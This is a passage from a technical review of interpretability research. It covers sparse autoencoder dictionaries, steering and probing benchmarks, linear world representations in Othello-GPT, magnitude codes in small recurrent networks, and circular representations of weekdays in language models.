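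Marks and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries to explain how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 dictionary entries accounted for most of this behaviour, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But when the researchers deleted the part of the activations that the dictionaries did not reconstruct, the model stopped working properly.

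### Changing what the model does

To steer with a dictionary, Templeton and colleagues fixed one entry at a chosen strength and let the model continue from the altered vector. They added the unexplained part back unchanged, so fixing entry i at strength a has a simple effect:

new x = x + (a − fi)·di

When researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge entry at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Adjusting the entries for deception, sycophancy and bias also changed the output in ways that fit their descriptions. Each intervention moves the activation vector along one direction, so it can succeed even if the rest of the dictionary is poor.

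These results establish that some directions affect behaviour, but not how many do. The researchers chose the examples because they worked and adjusted the strengths by hand. Successful steering also doesn't mean that the direction is exactly the one the network uses. Steering with a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the network's own would still produce 60% of the effect along the network's direction, plus side effects in other directions.

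Marks and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a classifier built on Pythia-70M and meant to identify people's professions. In its training data, gender matched profession perfectly, so the classifier had come to rely on gender. They found 67 dictionary entries that influenced the classifier, judged from their descriptions that 55 were irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24% to 76%. Removing 55 random entries instead left it at 24%. In this case the descriptions were accurate enough to use in choosing which entries to remove, which is much better evidence of their quality than a few striking examples.

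### Do dictionaries beat simpler methods?

If a dictionary contains the network's own features, its entries should be good at detecting and steering concepts. In 2025, two groups compared dictionaries with methods that learn from labelled examples, and both found that the dictionaries performed worse at these tasks. Shi and colleagues summarise the results.

Wu and colleagues created AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. Five supervised methods, including ordinary probes, detected these concepts better than dictionary entries did. For steering, a judge model gave each text a combined score from 0 to 2 for being fluent, following the instructions and including the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The best method that edited activations scored 0.543, a direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 0.239, and dictionary entries scored 0.165.

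Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on dictionary entries with probes on raw activations across 113 datasets. They included conditions where a dictionary might help, such as few examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. The dictionary probes did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. Newer dictionaries have not changed this result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a design that clearly outperforms earlier autoencoders on one probing benchmark but only marginally on these 113 datasets.

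The autoencoder's fast encoder may cause some of the shortfall. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaces it with a slower method that searches for the best sparse combination of features for each input. On Gemma-2-2B, this method beat a standard autoencoder on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. It also beat probes on raw activations on six of the eight, but the average gain over the probes was only 0.2 points, so better encoding mostly brings the dictionary level with a simple probe.

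*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic activations generated from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature had its own direction, so the basic account of superposition was true by construction. The features also had realistic correlations and hierarchies, so that, for example, "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" was. The best autoencoder detected features with an F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes. Poor detection by autoencoders in a language model is therefore compatible with superposition.

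Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended the dictionaries in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that AxBench had relied on poor labels that a language model had written for the entries. They instead matched entries to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with these entries worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of added weights, but still worse than prompting.

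The reply shows that bad labels can make good directions look useless. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches for each site, after discarding entries that seemed unlikely to affect the output. Their results show that a dictionary contains some effective directions, but it may not have one for every concept a researcher might name. They also used labelled data to find the entries, which removes part of the dictionary's advantage over a probe. The reply concerns steering, so it doesn't affect the results on detection. A probe is usually the better choice for a concept known in advance, but a dictionary can help researchers find concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

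### Entries that split or go silent

As a dictionary grows, one entry often splits into several more specific ones. An entry for "bank" might become separate entries for investment banks and river banks. The larger dictionary could be revealing finer detail in the model, but the sparsity penalty used in training can also cause splitting by itself.

Suppose "red" and "circle" have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1. Representing them with separate entries gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "red circle" entry pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. With four colours and four shapes, training would therefore favour sixteen entries, one per combination, over one entry for each of the eight features that generated the data.

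In a more extreme example, Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had two features by construction. A dictionary of 1,000 random entries achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two entries.

The incentive to activate fewer entries can also leave an entry inactive when its concept is present. The word "short" always starts with S, so a single entry for "short" that includes the first-letter information can replace two active entries. Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-2B, where an entry for words beginning with S was inactive on "short". Deleting the separate entry for "short" lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while deleting any other entry changed it by less than 0.5. Someone using the first entry to detect words beginning with S would miss "short",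 an exception not mentioned in the entry's description.

Leask and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries both add information that smaller ones miss and repackage information they already have. Adding entries from a larger dictionary that had no close match in a smaller one reduced the smaller one's squared error by about 10%. But many entries could be broken down further. A second autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, explained 55% of their variance using about four of its own 2,304 directions for each. No single dictionary size appears to give a list that is both complete and made up of entries that can't be broken down.

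Splitting and silent entries come from a penalty that favors using few entries, whether or not those entries match the features. They don't count against superposition, because they can occur even when features don't interfere. In the examples with red circles and the letter S, the underlying features can be perpendicular.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different entries. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, often fewer than half of the entries appear in both. The figure depends heavily on the dictionary and on what counts as a match. For two small dictionaries of 3,072 entries, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

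Common features with clear meanings tend to recur across dictionary training runs, while rare ones vary. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the recurring entries carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the model's output. The other entries had little effect individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in each run. Different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and if something similar happens here, the subspace is a property of the model, but the individual directions within it depend partly on the dictionary's training run.

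### Directions held near random values

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how well a dictionary would score if it could barely learn its directions. They began with artificial data containing 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions.

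This is a hard test because the typical interference from 20 active features is √(20/100), or 0.45, in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions. The fourth design, TopK, still recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

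The researchers then trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In another, the directions stayed fixed at random values drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. The scores below are for one design at layer 12.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions held near random values | Directions fixed at random values |
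|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 |
| Detecting a concept with five entries | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 |

The editing test replaces some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. In another test, one language model described each entry and another used the description to predict which passages would activate the entry. The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90, and the one held near random values scored 0.88.

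These results seriously weaken the usual argument that a dictionary must have found real features because it scores well. They give less support to the claim that the directions are meaningless, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to something learned. That is a large learned component, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The detection tests also use only the strengths, which come from an encoder that trained freely in both versions.

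Korznikov and colleagues also did the opposite, fixing the encoder's weights at random values and training the directions. This version scored 0.638 for detection with one entry and 0.641 for editing. It did better than guessing partly because, with so many entries, some will match a concept by chance.

Other tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. In the table, the trained dictionary has a bigger lead when the detector can use five entries. Makelov and colleagues tested whether a few edits could control how GPT-2 decides which of two people a sentence refers to. A dictionary with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not a rejection of the method.

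### Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis

In a November 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". They point out that polysemantic neurons can have other causes and that autoencoders can find interpretable entries even without superposition.

The millions of entries in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary do not prove that the model uses superposition, because researchers choose the size of a dictionary. In the example of the two clouds of points, 1,000 entries can describe data with only two features. To show superposition, researchers would have to show that the dictionary contains more distinct features of the model than the layer has dimensions. Steering experiments have tested entries one at a time, and tests of whole dictionaries mostly measure results that can also come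 from splitting or random directions.

A count that stayed the same as the dictionary grew would be better evidence. According to Shi and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) found something similar by splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations. They divided the weights of a small language model into simple components and trained the division so that the model would still work if any combination of the components marked unimportant were removed. Between about 6,500 and 7,000 components stayed in use as the number available varied eightfold, whereas in comparable dictionaries the number of entries in use grew with the dictionary. However, the components are pieces of computation, so counting them does not measure how many features a layer stores, and removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components still changed the output drastically.

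## An Othello model and a recurrent network: are features always directions?

A sparse autoencoder can only describe activations as sums of directions, so it would return directions even if the network stored information in some other way. Small networks trained on artificial tasks are a fairer test, because researchers know what information the network needs and can look for it in any format. In two such cases, the first results suggested that the features were not directions. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers later found directions by looking for different features. In small recurrent networks that repeat short sequences, the search for directions failed, and a code based on magnitude explained the behaviour instead.

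### A board that linear probes could not read

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 dimensions on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, such as "A4", without the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

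The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer of ReLUs was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, although on the untrained network it did hardly better than a linear probe.

To check that the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched a board with one square changed. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could reach. The researchers concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential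 way".

### My discs and yours

Chris Olah suspected that the model stored the board linearly using different features, and that the nonlinear probe was computing each disc's color from them. Neel Nanda independently had the same idea and found the features in a weekend, as he describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. His clue was a set of neurons that fired on every other move. The model plays both sides and represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent.

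A short calculation shows why linear probes for black and white failed. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let s be +1 when black is playing and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and s are equal. If the model stores m and s along two directions, a linear readout computes

a·m + b·s + c

The results for the two cases where the disc is black, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the results for the two cases where it is white, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Therefore no such readout can be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. A probe with ReLUs can compute ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s), which is 2 for black and 0 for white. Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had learned something similar.

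Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the probes at every layer. The best linear probe for classifying squares as black, white or empty was 75.0% accurate, and the best nonlinear probe was 98.7% accurate. A linear probe for classifying them as mine, yours or empty reached 99.6%.

The directions also worked for steering. The researchers turned an opponent's disc into the current player's by adding the "mine" direction for that square at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the 0.12 from the nonlinear method. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) likewise found that editing the linear board representation at certain layers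 changed the model's predictions.

The result supports the claim that features are directions, but it doesn't test whether features can outnumber dimensions, because the board needs at most two dimensions per square, or 128 of the model's 512. Late in a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe can read the whole board, so it probably has a second method for those positions.

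### Recurrent networks that store order as magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU reads one token at a time and updates a single activation vector. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and had to repeat them in order. Their activation vectors had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions, and even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

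By the end of the input, the activation vector has to contain the whole sequence. The smallest networks seem to use roughly the same direction for a token wherever it appears, and to record its position by the length of its vector. The researchers call this an "onion representation" because the network peels off one token at a time. Under the basic account, each position would instead have its own directions.

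They also built a simplified version in which each token enters at 0.4 times the strength of the one before. Suppose there are two tokens, A with the vector (1, 0) and B with the vector (0, 1). The four possible two-token sequences are then:

| Sequence | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.4, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.4) |
| B, A | (0.4, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.4) |

To repeat a sequence, the network outputs the token with the larger entry, subtracts that token's vector and reads the next token from what is left. For "B, A", it outputs B and subtracts (0, 1), leaving (0.4, 0), which it reads as A. In longer sequences, the first token still has the largest entry, because all the later ones together contribute less than 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67.

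A linear readout can recover the first token by subtracting the second entry from the first, but it can't recover the second token. The four vectors lie on a straight line, and their second tokens, in order along that line, are A, B, A, B. A weighted sum plus a constant changes sign at most once along a line, so it can't separate the As from the Bs. The network has to remove the first token before it can read the second.

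### Where directions did appear

Csordás and colleagues tested three kinds of edit. In the first, they searched for a separate set of dimensions for each position and replaced its contents with those from another sequence. In the second, they did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. In the third, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, scaling both to suit the position. An edit succeeded if the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly.

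| Dimensions in the network | Separate dimensions for each position | Separate dimensions for each pair | Scaling by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The networks with 512 or more dimensions stored each position in its own directions, and those with 256 did so for pairs. A GRU's gates control how much of each new token enters the vector. In a 1,024-dimensional network, the gates for different entries closed abruptly at different positions, which gave each position its own entries. In a 64-dimensional network, all the gates closed gradually together, so later tokens entered more weakly.

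The scaling edit also works on the large networks, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores position as magnitude. The edit learns a separate scale for every entry, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that this lets it imitate the abrupt gates. The separate scales also let a token's direction change somewhat between positions, unlike in the simplified version.

A control experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, and so could not peel off tokens. With 64 dimensions, these networks still solved the task, and the edit for pairs succeeded 95% of the time. The search for directions can therefore work at this size when they exist. A linear probe recovered 89% of whole sequences from these networks but only 1% from the ordinary ones. A nonlinear probe recovered only 4% from the ordinary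 ones, so the kind of probe that worked for Othello would have missed the magnitude code.

Csordás and colleagues attribute the magnitude code to a shortage of space. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 token-position pairs, while the magnitude code needs only 30 directions. But the control networks managed with directions in 64 dimensions, so space can't be the whole explanation. The feedback from the network's own outputs, which makes peeling possible, also matters.

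### Packing two numbers into one

The magnitude code resembles the scheme from Elhage and colleagues that packed 0.74 and 0.3 into 0.73. In general, the scheme stores two numbers x and y as

t = (floor(Zx) + y)/Z

where floor rounds down to a whole number and Z is the number of levels kept for x. With Z = 5, x = 0.62 and y = 0.35, Zx is 3.1, which rounds down to 3, so t = 3.35/5 = 0.67. To unpack it, multiply by 5 to get 3.35. The fractional part is y, and the whole part places x between 0.6 and 0.8.

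If the readout outputs the middle of that range, the mean squared error for x is 1/(12 × 25), or 0.0033. Storing only y and outputting 0.5 for x would give an error of 0.083, 25 times as large.

But a small error in t can cause large errors in the unpacked values. If y is 0.98 instead, t is 0.796. An error of 0.01 would change t to 0.806, which unpacks to an x between 0.8 and 1 and a y of 0.03. Even the modest interference of 0.07 in the earlier 4,096-dimensional example is larger than that, so this scheme would work poorly in a layer that relied heavily on superposition.

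A network can approximate the sharp jumps with steep slopes, and even a crude version with Z = 3 worked better than storing only one of the numbers or their average. But Elhage and colleagues estimated that packing and unpacking would take 36 neurons in total. Training would also have to make packing and unpacking match, and the network would usually need to unpack the numbers before computing with them, since most of its computation is linear. Their intuition was that superposition would do better when there are many sparse features.

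The small GRUs avoid much of this difficulty. Their gates produce the scaling, the output layer picks out the strongest token, and the feedback loop removes that token. This works because the task requires the tokens in the order the network stored them. A network that had to look up the seventh token directly could not use the same method. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, but did not test any.

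### What would count against the hypothesis

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argued that some features need several dimensions. Olah later defined linearity, in Anthropic's bulletin (2024), as requiring only that features add and scale, however many dimensions they have. A probe for one particular value of a multidimensional feature still tests for a direction, so Olah argues that results like the Othello one still support linearity.

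The small GRUs still contradict the hypothesis under this wider definition. In the two-token example, scaling A's vector from 1 to 0.4 changes its meaning from "A is first" to "A is second", whereas under Olah's definition it should only weaken "A is first".

The additive part of the definition holds in the example, because each activation vector is the sum of one vector per token and position. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the network represents these features linearly, but they are not linearly accessible. The GRUs are therefore a counterexample only if the hypothesis requires scaling or linear readout as well as addition.

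A defender could also choose different features. Each token's feature could be a sum that includes 1 if the token comes first, 0.4 if it comes second, 0.16 if it comes third, and so on. The simplified network's activation vector is exactly the sum of the token directions, each multiplied by its token's feature. Elhage and colleagues conceded that nonlinear schemes can count as linear ones with "more exotic features". But the hypothesis becomes trivial if each neuron's activation can count as a feature, because every activation vector in every network is then a sum of directions. In the discussion of his post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith calls it "a common move" to rescue the hypothesis with a vaguer definition of "feature".

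Olah's Othello prediction also relied on redefining the features, but it was riskier. Nanda argues, in a comment published with the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, that the hypothesis "faced genuine risk of falsification". The new features had to be simple, a linear readout had to recover them in new games, and changing the activations along their directions had to produce the right legal moves. In the GRU example, the redefined numbers determine the output, since the network picks the token with the largest number. But a researcher would want to know which token is second in the sequence, and the numbers don't give a linear readout of that.

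The Othello test could still support the idea that features are directions more easily than it could refute it. By Nanda's account, Olah predicted that suitable features existed but did not name them. If Nanda had found nothing, a defender of the idea could have replied that Nanda had not tried the right features. A prediction that names the features in advance would be easier to refute.

### Evidence from larger models

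The small GRUs refute the claim that every network stores all its features as directions, but they are little evidence about large language models. In large language models, single directions work well for some behaviours, such as refusal, and poorly for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average difference between the model's activations for answers that showed a behaviour and its activations for answers that did not.

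Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture a behaviour. One label, such as a personality trait, could cover several features, each with its own direction, so this doesn't necessarily mean the underlying features are nonlinear. Braun also found that different types of prompt gave steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

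Lee and colleagues warn that evidence for one linear feature doesn't justify assuming that another is linear too. Their survey includes a study by Merullo and colleagues, which found no linear representation in two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for relations whose members rarely appear together in the training data, such as some companies and their CEOs. This is weaker evidence than the GRU experiments that some features aren't directions, because the models may not have learned these relations. In the GRU experiments, Csordás and colleagues identified another format and used it to control the network's output.

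## Days of the week: a circle or seven separate points?

The days of the week are the best-studied case in which a language model seems to need more than one direction to represent a single concept. Several models arrange the seven days in a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Karkada and colleagues showed that patterns of co-occurrence in text can produce such a circle, so we can't tell from the circle alone whether the model uses it or whether the points between Monday and Tuesday represent anything. Researchers have since tested both possibilities, mostly on the same few models.

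### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Any two ordinary features span a plane, so a two-dimensional pattern is not enough to show that a feature is two-dimensional. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT proposed a stricter definition. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its space splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

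- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this, because knowing one reveals little about the other.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that a share of the inputs lies entirely within a lower-dimensional piece (b = 0) and the rest lie elsewhere. An example is a set of dog breeds that each have their own direction, with only one breed active at a time.

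If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible. A full circle is irreducible. Its points have the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), which are not independent because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1. Rotating the axes doesn't change this. Also, no straight line contains more than two points of the circle.

If the days are seven exact points on a circle and all are equally common, a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the probability, so they count as a mixture under the paper's formula. Whether anything lies between the days therefore affects whether they meet the definition. Real activations scatter around each day, and Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores. The first measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation where this is lowest. The second is the largest share of points that fits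 inside a narrow band.

They then revised the superposition hypothesis to allow for irreducible features:

h = V1·f1 + V2·f2 + V3·f3 + …

Each feature's f is now a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the columns of its V span a subspace, such as a plane. Every direction in one feature's subspace must be nearly perpendicular to every direction in the others. As before, there are far more features than dimensions, and only a few features are active at once. An ordinary feature has a V with one column.

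The number of subspaces that fit still grows exponentially with the width d. Engels and colleagues proved that at least (1/m)·exp(C·d·t²/m²) of them fit, where m is the number of dimensions per feature, t is the largest overlap allowed and C is a constant. By this bound, two-dimensional features need about four times the width that one-dimensional features do. The width actually needed may be much smaller, because the proof's lower and upper bounds on the number that fit are far apart.

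### Finding circles in a dictionary

Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a single direction, but several entries together can still reveal a circle. Two entries can span the circle's plane, but then most points on the circle need both to be active. A larger dictionary lowers the sparsity penalty by spacing many entries around the circle, so that each point needs only the nearest ones. With ten evenly spaced entries, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81. Grouping entries that point in similar directions should therefore put the entries for a circle in one cluster.

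Engels and colleagues first recovered two artificial circles this way. They then divided about 25,000 dictionary entries from GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and looked through roughly half of the clusters. One held the days of the week in a circle, another held the months, and a third held the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the two scores for irreducibility, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th.

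In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and again found circles for days and months, but no other clearly irreducible feature. They could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their method misses most of them. The Mistral circles also contained a few extra words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

### Changing the starting day

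Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions answered correctly | Month questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did no better at the arithmetic than guessing, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers.

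For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a probe at the word for the starting day to predict the day's position on a circle from the activation vector's first five principal components. They then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. This left the position on the circle as the only information about the starting day at that word.

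In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation vector from a question about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the model scored the answer for the new day an average of 2.58 higher than the original answer, which means odds of about 13 to 1. When the researchers used the plane from the dictionary cluster instead, the margin was 2.01, or about 7 to 1. But the dictionary's plane also worked at layer 6 without refitting, with a margin of 2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect there.

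They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that the model reads the starting day from the circle. It doesn't show that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle, because a model that used the angle only to look up the starting day would respond the same way.

### Adding without the circle

Llama-3.1-8B answered the month questions by adding ordinary numbers at the final word instead of rotating a circle, and Feucht and colleagues found that it does the same with weekdays. *A Geometric Calculator*, a short account by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, reports that one mechanism answers both "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?".

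That mechanism relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 15 neurons that mattered most for weekday questions were all among the 28.

When Feucht and colleagues copied a weekday sum into an ordinary addition problem, the answer came out four too high, as though the model counted Monday as 5 instead of 1. They have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the days, unlike the months, have no standard numbering.

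The model's mistakes are also evidence against rotation. If the model rotated around a circle, going from November to February would be no harder than going from January to April. But the published accuracies imply that, on questions with gaps of up to a year, Llama got all 66 answers right when the count stayed within the calendar year and only 52 of 78 when it ran past December. The same comparison is inconclusive for weekdays, where Llama got 20 of 21 right within the week and 25 of 28 past its end.

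These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the model's representation of the starting day at the word for that day, before the model had moved this information to the position where it does the addition. The model could therefore use the circle to identify the starting day without using it to add. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so Mistral may work differently.

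### Steering along a curve

The interventions so far moved the model from one day to another. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) examined the route between days in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation vector at the final token in layer 28 of 32. They then averaged the vectors for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

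They drew a second curve through the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists p and q was

‖√p − √q‖/√2

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The outputs also formed a rough circle, because a model that favours Monday gives most of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday. Goodfire's *Manifold Steering*, the company's summary of the work, describes the outputs as seven clusters arranged around it.

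For weekdays, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. The weekday match is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation included points between the days that came from the fitted curves instead of real inputs. Also, on a perfect circle, straight-line distances and distances around the edge would already have a correlation of about 0.98.

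The steering experiment is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line through the middle of the circle, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. The total distance from the output curve was 0.34 for the curved route and 0.93 for the straight one. However, steering along the curve changed only the 64 strongest components of the activation vector, while straight-line steering replaced the whole vector, so the two methods differed in more than their routes.

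They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The paths they found stayed fairly close to the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

Together these results show that steering between days works better along the curve than along a straight line. They are weaker evidence about what the points between the days represent. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, the model splits its probability between the two names. It may be representing a time around midnight, it may be unsure of the day, or the steered activation may only give both names similar scores.

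### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim challenged the idea that the ring is continuous. They built the curve in the same way but intervened much earlier, at layer 2, on the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then moved the activation around the ring in equal increments and measured what changed at the end of the sentence. Each increment changed very little near a day but a lot between days, so the response resembled a staircase with seven steps.

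They also calculated how strongly a tiny change to the layer-2 activation would affect layer 28, at points on, inside and outside the ring. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. Previous work had found that activations from real inputs tend to lie in such regions, so this suggests that the model has seven states for the days and processes activations between them as atypical.

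The size of the effect depends on the model and on the direction of the change. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

In GPT-2 XL, the spokes are barely visible except in changes along the ring. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the pattern came only from the model's scores for the seven weekday names. When they removed those names from the output, the pattern became much weaker, but seven peaks remained. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know why insensitive regions form or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

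### Why the layer matters

Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth changes and Gupta and colleagues found steps, partly because they intervened at different depths in the network. A change at layer 28 passes through only a few more layers before the output, while a change at layer 2 passes through nearly the whole network, where many layers can pull it towards the nearest day.

A simple model shows how small pulls can add up. Suppose Monday is at position 0, Tuesday is at 1, and each layer changes a position x to

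x − 0.1·sin(2πx)

A position of 0.3 becomes 0.20 after one layer and 0.02 after four, which is almost exactly Monday. Likewise, 0.7 becomes 0.98 after four layers, almost exactly Tuesday. Intervening before the last of these layers would produce a fairly gradual response, while intervening before the first would produce a jump. Gupta and colleagues observed this kind of sharpening in Llama, where the contrast between the days and the gaps grew from layer to layer.

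The two experiments also changed different things. On the arithmetic questions, steering at the word for the starting day worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22. Steering at the answer's position had no effect until layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues located the addition. The early intervention therefore changes the day in the question, and the late one changes an answer that the model has nearly finished computing. We would expect a smooth response at layer 28 because the model is about to convert the activation into probabilities, which can always shift gradually. That response is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between two days in earlier layers.

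### Looking for something between the days

If the ring is continuous, some inputs, such as phrases that specify a time of day, should produce activations between the days. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, the activation for "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and the one for "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

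Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama with 22 clock times, in sentences such as "It was 9pm on Tuesday." Early and late times shifted the activation in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if each day filled its share of the circle, times near midnight would have been 22 to 30 degrees from the centre of the day.

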